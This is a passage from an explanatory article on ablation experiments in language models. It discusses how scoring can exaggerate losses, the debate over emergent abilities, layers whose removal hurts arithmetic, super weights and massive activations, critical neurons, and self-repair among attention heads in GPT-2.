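A sudden change can also arise within a single step. If the model always writes the token with the highest logit, a gradual loss of logit margin doesn't change the answer until another token's logit becomes the highest, as in the earlier example of five components.

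Nepal and colleagues used a common form of random sampling instead of always taking the top token. The program divides the logits by a temperature of 0.7 and converts them to probabilities. It then applies another threshold, keeping only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.9, and draws one of them at random.

Suppose only two digits are in contention. With a margin of 1.6, the right one has a probability of about 91%. That is enough to reach 0.9 without the other, so the program always picks it. With a margin of 1.5, its probability is 89.5%, so the wrong digit is included in the draw and the program picks it about one time in ten. In an answer with 20 choices this close, that 0.1 fall in the margin would cut accuracy from 100% to 11%. Few real answers depend on so many close choices, but the example shows how sharp a drop in accuracy the last stage of text generation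 can produce.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The scoring argument comes from a debate about larger models, not damaged ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In an example from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a network) gets 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%.

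Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, if the answer has four digits and errors are independent, the addition scores correspond to getting a single digit right about 32%, 53% and 95% of the time. The second increase is still larger than the first, but it follows a thirteenfold increase in model size rather than a doubling. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored models from the GPT-3 family by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens of an answer would have to change to make it right, the sharp jump became a smooth improvement.

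Critics have questioned whether the smoother metrics measure the ability at all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is one token away from the right answer but off by 7,000.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers (lower is better). On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model's probabilities depend on the question. The same paper reports that some abilities still appear at a tipping point under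 continuous metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies equally well to ablation, where a gradual loss of reliability can look like the abrupt loss of an ability. The replies to it suggest that a test of whether a damaged model can still calculate should give partial credit for correct steps, but none for a wrong answer that merely resembles the right one. The drop in the GSM8K score is also real, in the sense that Qwen without layer 23 would be useless for solving math word problems. The scoring argument only undermines the inference that a steep drop means the skill was located in the missing layer.

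### Why these layers and not others

Removing layer 23 lowered accuracy more than removing its neighbours did, and neither the scoring nor random variation can explain why. On this simple model, accuracy is the chance of getting a step right raised to the 20th power. This exaggerates the differences between layers but keeps their order, so if accuracy is lowest without layer 23, the chance of getting a step right is also lowest without it. Random variation on 1,000 questions amounts to only about 1.5 percentage points.

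It is less clear how much the agreement between variants adds. The variants in each family share the same pre-training, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Their agreement shows that the sensitivity existed before post-training and survived it, which answers the question Nepal and colleagues asked. It doesn't show what the sensitive layer does, since a layer that only kept vectors in a range later layers could use would also stay critical through post-training. Qwen and Llama were pre-trained separately, and their critical layers are at quite different depths, about four fifths of the way through Qwen and about halfway through Llama. So if there is a layer for mathematics, it isn't at the same relative depth in every transformer.

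Song and colleagues conclude that distillation spreads reasoning ability more evenly over the layers, which appears to contradict the claim that post-training leaves the pattern alone. Their measurements are closer to those of Nepal and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. The base and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B both lost 60 percentage points or more on GSM8K in the worst regions, and the distilled version was only slightly more robust in its deeper layers. In single layers of the distilled model, replacing the weight matrix that writes attention's output to the residual stream with the base model's version lowered the score by at most about 6 points. Distillation seems to have changed the size of the drops more than their location.

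In the preprint *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) went beyond ablation and found better evidence that later layers matter for reasoning. They first used the method of Nepal and colleagues on a Qwen model that handles images as well as text, and found that mathematics depended mostly on the last third of its layers. They then froze one third of the layers at a time during reinforcement learning, so that training could not change them. Freezing the middle or last third removed most of the benefit of the training, while freezing the first third mattered much less. Copying trained layers into the model as it was before reinforcement learning also improved its reasoning.

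These results concern the improvement from one kind of training, and they locate it only to within nine or ten layers. But freezing and copying test different things from ablation, and all three suggest that the later part of the network matters. Li and colleagues caution that high sensitivity to ablation indicates "necessity under intervention, not sufficiency or exclusive responsibility". Their test also limited each answer to 128 tokens, so a layer could look critical for reasoning if ablating it made the model's answers longer.

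### Trivia is an uneven comparison

The claim that the critical layers are specific to mathematics rests on a comparison with TriviaQA, which differs from the mathematical tests in more than subject. Even on trivia, the distilled models of both families had to reason before they answered, and the prompt for Llama's base and reinforcement-learning variants ended with an instruction to think step by step. These variants had no critical layer for trivia either, which suggests that writing a longer answer is not enough to cause a sudden drop in performance.

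However, the steps of a trivia answer do not depend on one another the way the steps of a calculation do. A model can make a false remark about an author's childhood and still name the right novel. Nepal and colleagues also scored trivia more leniently. They counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, so one that mentioned several names could earn full marks, whereas a mathematical reply had to give the right final value.

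Song and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the questions the same and changing only how the model answered. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In one condition, the model wrote nothing, and the option it gave the highest probability was taken as its answer. Removing a layer from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B then caused a large drop in performance only if that layer was one of the first few. When the same models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The ability to answer MMLU questions therefore appeared to depend on different layers when the answer format changed.

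Mathematics questions that required no written working did not produce a large drop either. Removing a layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy by at most 6 points on MathQA, a multiple-choice test on which the model's answer was the option it rated most likely. This may understate the damage, since a model that starts close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in the worst cases. The largest drops thus appear when the model has to both do mathematics and write down the steps.

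### Code, summaries and single digits

In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues extended the single-layer tests to a third model, Mistral-7B, and to two tasks besides GSM8K, the HumanEval+ programming problems and XSUM summarization. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, and those layers varied by model and task. Summaries stayed about as good as before, except when removing a layer damaged the model's writing in general.

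Compounding predicts some of this. One wrong bracket can stop a program from running, much as one wrong digit ruins a sum, but no single wrong word ruins a summary. Compounding alone accounts less well for the variation between tasks. If removing a layer only made every kind of step slightly less reliable, mathematics and programming should suffer most from losing the same layers in any given model.

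The team then looked at how the damaged models failed. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text was largely intact, though in some cases, such as Qwen without layer 2, the model did repeat itself or become incoherent. Mistral became far more repetitive without layer 24, but its scores held up because it gave a valid answer before it began to ramble.

Calculation was a better explanation. To test it without written working, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, each with a one-digit answer, and looked only at the first token of the reply. They recorded whether the correct digit was the most probable token and how much probability the model assigned to it. Removing layers near the middle of Llama lowered both measures substantially, and these were roughly the same layers whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K.

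This is the most direct evidence that scoring is not the whole explanation. The answer is a single token, so errors can't compound across steps, and the probability of the right digit is a continuous measure with no threshold. But the evidence only supports a claim about arithmetic, not reasoning in general. The task is also unusual because the model has to do two operations at once without writing down the intermediate result, 12. The intact Llama model got only about 60% of these problems right.

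The programming results make it harder to defend the claim that layer 23 of Qwen is specific to mathematical reasoning, the skill it seemed to carry. Without that layer, Qwen also makes many more errors in matching brackets in code. Arithmetic and bracket matching might share some computation there. Or the layer might contribute to many kinds of output, and its loss might show only where a single token has to be exactly right.

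### How far retraining restores the loss

A little retraining should restore a skill that was only slightly disturbed, as it did in the VGG-19 image network. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen and eight each from Llama and Mistral, about a quarter of each model. They then retrained all remaining weights on nearly 54,000 GSM8K solutions generated by the original models.

Even retraining aimed at GSM8K itself left all three models well below their intact scores. Qwen recovered from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4% when intact. Llama went from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3%, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%.

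Errors compound across steps here too. If a typical solution had 20 steps, a drop of only 1.6% in the reliability of each step would explain Qwen's remaining gap, so the steps might have recovered almost completely. The one-digit problems are better evidence because they don't require a chain of steps. After a lighter form of retraining, on general instructions instead of GSM8K, a pruned Llama still scored about 50% on them, compared with 60% when intact.

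The team also tested Minitron, a publicly available model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the one-digit problems fell from 58% before pruning to 13% after, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Training on nearly 100 billion further tokens did not restore the lost accuracy. Minitron's developers report better results after extra training on mathematics and code, so the loss need not be permanent.

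Slow recovery is some evidence that the missing layers did work the remaining layers could not easily take over. It does not show which of the seven or more missing layers did that work, or whether the work was specific to arithmetic.

### The same kind of damage seen through perplexity

A researcher who measured only perplexity might conclude that few single layers matter. In LLaMA-2-7B, an older relative of the Llama model above, removing just one layer raises perplexity by less than 0.5 in most cases. The intact model's perplexity is 5.47, according to *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, and removing layer 12, the most dispensable, added 0.22.

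These increases are larger than they look. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token. When perplexity rises from 5.47 to 5.97, this mean falls from 18.3% to 16.8%, a relative loss of about 8%. In the earlier example, a loss of about 8% per step was enough to reduce accuracy on 20-step questions from 90% to 19%. The two quantities are not interchangeable, since much of ordinary text is unpredictable even for a perfect reader, but the comparison shows that a change that looks harmless on one scale can be severe on another.

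Perplexity can also miss severe damage that affects only a few tokens. Most words in a text require no arithmetic, so a model could lose the ability to divide and its perplexity over a large body of text would hardly change. The same study compared two selections of four layers to remove from LLaMA-2-7B. One gave better perplexity, 7.9 against 8.5, but worse average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, 65.1% against 68.2%.

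### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish a small general loss from damage to arithmetic with experiments that mostly need no new technique.

| Experiment | If scoring magnifies a small general loss | If the layer does arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Supply correct working up to a given step and test the next step alone | Every kind of step becomes slightly less reliable | Calculations fail often, and choosing the operation is nearly unaffected |
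| Give partial credit for each correct step | The score falls only a little | The score falls sharply on calculations |
| Compare questions with 1, 2, 5 and 20 steps | One-step questions are almost unharmed | One-step sums already fail |
| Use long, exact tasks without arithmetic, matched to GSM8K for length | A cliff appears at the same layer | No cliff appears |

The first experiment is the most informative because it removes compounding altogether. It would also show whether the printed answers, in which the plan is sound but the division fails, are typical. In the third experiment, if each step loses the same share of its reliability, the logarithm of the ratio of the damaged model's accuracy to the intact model's should fall linearly as the number of steps increases.

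Graded removal would show whether the suddenness is in the model or in the scoring. Instead of deleting a layer, the experimenter multiplies its contribution by a number a and lowers a gradually from 1 to 0:

output = input + a × f(input)

If the probability of the right digit declines smoothly while accuracy on whole problems suddenly collapses, the scoring causes the collapse. If the probability also drops abruptly at some value of a, the model itself has a threshold. The early stages of this experiment have another advantage, because slightly weakening a layer gives the layers above it more familiar inputs than removing it does.

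The one-digit test of Shrestha and colleagues partly covers the third experiment, and its result suggests that the damage to arithmetic is real. Their finding about brackets makes the fourth experiment more urgent. A suitable task for it would be copying a long list of names in reverse order, which requires precision but no calculation. If Qwen also fails at this without layer 23, it would be wrong to call that layer a layer for mathematics.

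## Weights and neurons whose loss disables the whole model

Qwen without layer 23 gets divisions wrong but still writes fluent English. Other models stop producing meaningful text when they lose a far smaller part. In Llama-7B, removing a single weight out of about 7 billion can be enough, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*.

Setting this weight to zero cut average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.1% to 35.1%, where guessing would score about 29%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight shifted probability from meaningful words to very common ones and punctuation, and made the comma about ten times as likely.

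When the team kept this weight and zeroed the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than it, accuracy stayed at 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08. They call such a weight a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they list, mostly in early layers.

### How one weight affects every later layer

An MLP block expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a weight matrix called the down-projection. The result goes into the residual stream. All the super weights sit in down-projections, where each output is a sum of products:

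output j = Σₖ (input k × weight jk)

If an input and the weight that multiplies it are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum and causes a spike in the output. Yu and colleagues can therefore find a super weight with a single prompt. They look for a layer where the down-projection has a spike in both its input and its output, and the positions of the two spikes identify the weight.

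The output spike is a massive activation, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The massive activations occur only at coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model writes to coordinate 2533.

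A preprint by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explains why the first token is special. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks transform it in the same way whatever text follows. This turns its vector towards a direction s to which one early MLP block responds extremely strongly:

output ≈ λ × (s · h)²

Here h is the token's vector as the block receives it, and λ is a very large number. In each of the seven models tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a spike when placed in first position.

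The residual stream then carries the spike through the later blocks. These blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the spike barely changes until a block near the end adds a value of similar size and opposite sign.

Meanwhile the spike changes what every block in between receives. Before each block, the model rescales the vector to a standard length, a step called normalization:

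normalized h = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, two of them massive and the rest 0.2.

| Entry | Before normalization | After normalization | After normalization, with both massive entries zeroed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First massive entry | 2,600 | 55 | 0 |
| Second massive entry | −1,500 | −32 | 0 |
| Each of the other 4,094 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

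The spike shrinks the ordinary entries to almost nothing, so later blocks receive nearly the same vector whatever the first word is. If the spike is removed, those entries become more than 200 times larger, and the vector varies with the first word.

Attention depends on this constant. The weights that a head assigns to tokens must add up to 1, even if none is useful. Many heads put most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A token whose vector hardly varies is an easy default target to learn. From the third layer of LLaMA2-7B onwards, just after the spike appears, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations. Removing the spike presumably makes many heads bring in unsuitable information at once.

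This mechanism explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the massive activation, the model regained about 42% of the average accuracy it had lost, but perplexity stayed above 700. The 42% figure may be unreliable, because two of the seven scores in that condition match the intact model's to the second decimal, which is odd for a model so badly damaged. The super weight also acts on every other token in the text, which may account for some of the remaining damage.

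### A signal that is the same for every text

To test the role of the massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became too large to compute, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%, so the model made no measurable use of the activations' variation between texts. They conclude that these activations work as biases, constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

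A signal that is the same for a question about Paris and a question about fractions can't contain the answer to either. The super weight itself can take at most 65,536 different values in the usual 16-bit format, which is far too few to encode a language or a method of calculation.

### Three neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose loss causes a collapse. They fed each model a 30-token passage 100 times, adding random noise to the token vectors, and ranked the neurons by how much their outputs changed. They then set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

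Losing three neurons was enough to disable Qwen2.5-72B, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400. The increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude cited in the paper's summary comes from the much smaller Gemma-7B, also after the loss of three neurons. Disabling other models took the loss of more neurons, up to 45 in Qwen2.5-32B, where perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101.

(Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, so they use the word much more broadly than most researchers do. Most of the critical ones belong to down-projections, where each output is what an MLP block adds to one coordinate of the residual stream.)

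A 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 collapsed suddenly as its three critical neurons were masked. It gave "Paris" a probability of 74% as the capital of France with one neuron masked, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with all three. The stopping rule guarantees that damage stays below tenfold until the last neuron is masked, but it doesn't guarantee that the earlier damage will be this small or the final damage this large.

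For two small models, the team also masked every possible combination of the four critical neurons. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

The exponential growth of perplexity with the model's average error doesn't explain this jump, although it can make a change look more abrupt than it is. If the four separate effects simply multiplied, perplexity would rise by less than 10%, but it rose about 88,000-fold. The four neurons are redundant, with a very large interaction effect. Any one of them is enough to keep the model close to normal, so removing each one separately would have shown nothing remarkable.

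A model that gave all 128,256 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. The final figure is twelve times higher, so the damaged model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. This suggests that its remaining parts are working on badly distorted input, much as Gregory's radio howls after losing a part.

The critical neurons may be the ones that create or cancel massive activations. They cluster in the first and last layers, and the ranking favours neurons with large outputs, since noise tends to change these more. Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at higher numerical precision, but this only rules out rounding errors. Their better evidence is that masking neurons ranked by activation size did far less damage, even with 1,000 neurons masked.

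### Cornerstone layers

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) had already found the same pattern with larger parts. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, they removed attention and MLP blocks one at a time from three models and tested each resulting model on six benchmarks, ranging from science questions to working out what a pronoun refers to. In Llama3-8B, removing the first attention block or either of the first two MLP blocks lowered accuracy by 29.3% on average, often to the level of guessing. Removing any other block lowered it by 1.6% on average. For Llama3-70B, the figures were 36.7% and 0.9%.

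Zhang and colleagues call these blocks cornerstone layers and hypothesize that they do the initial processing on which all later layers build. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations also arise in the second MLP block, so losing them may explain part of the collapse in Llama3-8B. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The third model, Mixtral-8x7B, has eight alternative MLP blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for any token. It depended less on its cornerstones and stayed above chance on five of the six tasks without them.

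The study also estimated each block's Shapley value, a game theory measure of how much the block adds to performance, averaged over many combinations of the other blocks. The top three blocks received 29 to 37% of the total. Shapley values add up to the whole, unlike the three drops of 100 points in the addition network described earlier. Each part of that network would get a third of the credit, which still wouldn't show which part does the adding.

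### Large weights that turn out to be harmless

In the preprint *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) show that size alone is a poor guide to these components. They zeroed weights in ten models. In five of them they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in each. In the other five they zeroed the two largest weights, and this had no measurable effect.

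Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but their data support a narrower conclusion because they changed both the search method and the models. Three of the five unaffected models are Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qin and colleagues found small sets of critical neurons in instruction-tuned versions of all three. These models can therefore collapse after losing a few parts, even though losing their largest weights does not cause the collapse.

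The damage seems to vary by model, though. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing massive activations badly damaged some models, including LLaMA-2-7B, and hardly affected others, such as Falcon-2-11B. The study found no clear indicator of which models would be badly damaged.

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) report another contrast, between LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the preprint *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Throughout the first half of its layers, a single channel (one coordinate of the vector) has very high values on all tokens. Removing this channel reduced accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems from 83% to zero. Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture, lost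 only 4 points when its largest channel was removed.

One possible reason is that Llama relies less on any one channel. Its largest channel changes from layer to layer, and several others are about as large. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) identifies three massive coordinates in the closely related Llama-3-8B, so removing one might leave enough of the signal in the others.

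### What a single benchmark would suggest

Removing one of these weights or neurons causes performance to drop sharply on almost any benchmark. A researcher who ran only one benchmark would likely conclude that the weight or neuron holds whatever skill that benchmark measures.

| Part removed | If this were the only test | Skill the part would seem to hold | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
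| One weight in Llama-7B | LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage): 73.5% to 0.5% | Following a long passage | Scores fell on all six other benchmarks too |
| Seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B | MATH: 44.2% to 0% | Mathematics | Programming, factual recall and four other tests also fell to zero |
| One channel in LLaDA-8B | GSM8K: 83% to 0% | Mathematics | The model repeats one word |

A random control doesn't expose this error. Li and Subramani's measure of necessity illustrates this if the 7,000 large weights serve as the control. LAMBADA accuracy was 69.9% without those weights and 0.5% without the super weight, so the super weight's necessity is (69.9 − 0.5)/73.5, or about 0.94. The control rules out the possibility that losing any large weight would have done the same, which makes the super weight look more important, but it doesn't show which skills depend on that weight.

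Testing the model on unrelated tasks exposes the error, and the most useful tasks have little in common with the original benchmark. If a part holds mathematical skill, removing it should leave the model able to summarize a news story. One of the seven tests Qin and colleagues used, GPQA Diamond, offers four possible answers per question. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the damaged models no longer gave recognizable answers.

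Perplexity on ordinary text is a quick first check, though a small rise is hard to interpret, as the previous section explained. A rise from 5.67 to 1,211 means the model can no longer predict ordinary prose, so it makes no sense to ask whether it has lost arithmetic in particular.

Reading a few answers is even quicker. In an example from Conzelmann and colleagues, LLaDA is asked how much someone must pay for 16 glasses and answers only with the word "buy", repeated over and over.

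Multiple-choice tests can hide a general collapse. When OLMo-7B lost its two super weights, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its score on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the model only had to rank four fixed answers, an ability that can survive severe damage to its writing. If they had compared this result with a test that requires written answers, the two weights could have seemed specific to whatever the second test measured. At least one of the unrelated tasks should therefore use the same answer format as the benchmark that collapsed.

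### What these components do

Super weights and the other parts in this section are necessary, at least in the networks that collapse without them, but they are not specific to any one skill. They resemble the transistors that every game needed on the 6502 chip. Llama-7B's super weight is best described as helping to produce a nearly constant signal that later layers learned to rely on for normalization and attention.

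Training experiments give some further evidence that skills are not stored in such weights. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on science questions while letting only selected weights change. Training 4,096 of its largest weights lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%, about chance level. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. Yu and colleagues never found more than six super weights in a model, so most of the 4,096 can't have been super weights in the original sense, and the result is better evidence about large weights in general.

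Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7B models from scratch with different forms of normalization. The standard design had activation spikes of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1, while a design with extra normalization inside each block had spikes of 92 and a perplexity of 10.0. These results suggest that a model can predict text equally well without massive activations, and that an existing model collapses without them only because its other weights developed alongside them.

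*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found contrary evidence. Small models with a separate, protected channel meant to stay clean rebuilt the same kind of spike inside it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that the spikes help keep training stable by limiting the correction signals passed back through the network. If so, part of their function ended with training, and ablating them in a finished model could not reveal it.

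## Name-moving heads in GPT-2 and the backups behind them

Removing one weight from Llama-7B ruins nearly everything the model does, although that weight holds no particular skill. By contrast, removing all the attention heads in GPT-2 small that are known to write the answer to one kind of question hardly affects the answer, even when they are removed at once.

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so they call the task indirect object identification. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, this margin averaged 3.56,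 and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### How the circuit picks a name

One can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. They worked backwards from the answer with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect along chosen paths only. They took the replacement values from the same sentences with three unrelated names.

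1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads, which rely on a further pair of heads earlier in the model, send much the same signal by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

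The evidence for the third step comes from the heads' weights rather than from a drop in performance. Wang and colleagues passed names through the weights of each name mover, as if the head were attending to that name alone, and checked whether the same name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. It was for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also used the circuit to work out how to fool the model. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when an extra sentence repeated "Mary" as well, but only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

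Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages, and the margin fell by only 5%, even though these heads are the strongest candidates for where GPT-2 small writes the name. They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found other heads writing the name. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject.

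In the preprint *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads with zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's margin was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, or 11%, and removing the eight backups as well lowered it by 1.30 in total. The drops from removing each of the eleven heads alone add up to only 0.67, so removing them together lowered the margin 1.9 times as much.

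### Two components, either of which is enough

For example, suppose components A and B can each add 2 to the logit of the right name, and the wrong name has a logit of 1. In one version of the network B always adds its 2, and in the other it does so only when A's output is missing.

| Components left | Accuracy in both versions | Margin if B always writes | Margin if B writes only when A is missing |
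|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| B only | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0% | −1 | −1 |

A researcher who removes A and then B sees no change in performance after the first removal and a collapse after the second, and may conclude that B holds the skill. A second researcher, who removes B first, sees the collapse after removing A. A third, who restores each component before removing the next, sees no collapse and may conclude that neither component matters. The network is the same in all three cases, so the inferred location depends on the order of removal.

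The two versions have identical accuracy but different margins. If B always writes, whether or not A is present, the redundancy is passive. The intact network has more support for the answer than it needs, and the margin falls by 2 at each removal. If B writes only when A is missing, B responds to the damage, and the margin stays at 1 until both components have been removed.

Freezing B also distinguishes a passive B from a responding one. The experimenter removes A but holds B's output at the value it had in the intact network. A passive B still adds 2, and the answer stays right. A responding B output zero in the intact network, so it adds nothing when frozen, the margin drops to −1, and the answer is wrong.

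The interaction effect also depends on the scale. In accuracy, the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 100 points in both versions. In margin, the excess is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 when B always writes and 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 when B responds. An interaction in accuracy may therefore come only from the threshold for a right answer, whereas an interaction in margin means that the effect of one component depends on whether the other is present.

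The GPT-2 results are given as margins, and they follow the pattern in which B responds. The loss at each step can be calculated from the figures Gong and colleagues report for each group and for both together.

| Order of removal | Margin lost at the first step | Margin lost at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers, then eight backups | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Eight backups, then three name movers | 0.30 | 1.00 |

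Whichever group is removed second appears more than three times as important as the group removed first. The freezing test is consistent with this. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model reduced the margin by a further 0.57, so part of the repair came from a change in what the backups did.

The backups become more important gradually instead of switching on only when the name movers fail. As Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in four equal steps, the margin fell from 2.58 to 2.50, 2.44, 2.40 and 2.36, and removing a backup did steadily more harm.

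These eleven heads do not account for the whole skill. Without them, the model still had a margin of about 1.27, nearly half the original, and preferred the right name for 71% of prompts.

### Where the repair comes from

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two quantities. The direct effect of a head is what its own output adds to the logit of the right token, with everything else held fixed. The ablation effect also includes every change that the removal causes in later parts of the model. In Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the definition is

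self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Gong and colleagues added up the direct effects of all the heads in GPT-2 small on the margin between the names, before and after removing the name movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
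|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to the backups, but by this count the backups supply only about half of the replacement. The other half comes from the remaining heads, which on balance had been lowering the right name's score and stopped doing so.

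Wang and colleagues first noticed that two of those heads lower the logit of the right name, which was puzzling. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the two heads do, mainly by studying the stronger one. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict another "love", because words often recur. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything from the head's output except this behaviour, they kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

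In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the two suppressing heads push "Mary" down a little. Ablating the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the suppression weakens and the margin partly recovers without any spare component. McDougall and colleagues calculate that these two heads account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads on this task.

When a name mover copies a name, the suppressing heads attend to that name more and the backups attend to it less. Without the name mover, the backups attend to the name more and copy it. It is still unclear what the backups detect. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' outputs that directly raises the correct name's logit, and most backups hardly reacted, so they must depend on something else in those outputs.

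### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

*The Hydra Effect* found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. The experimenters applied resample ablation to one attention or MLP block at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18's attention block made layer 20's attention block contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

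Wang and colleagues guessed that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The study conjectures that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness.

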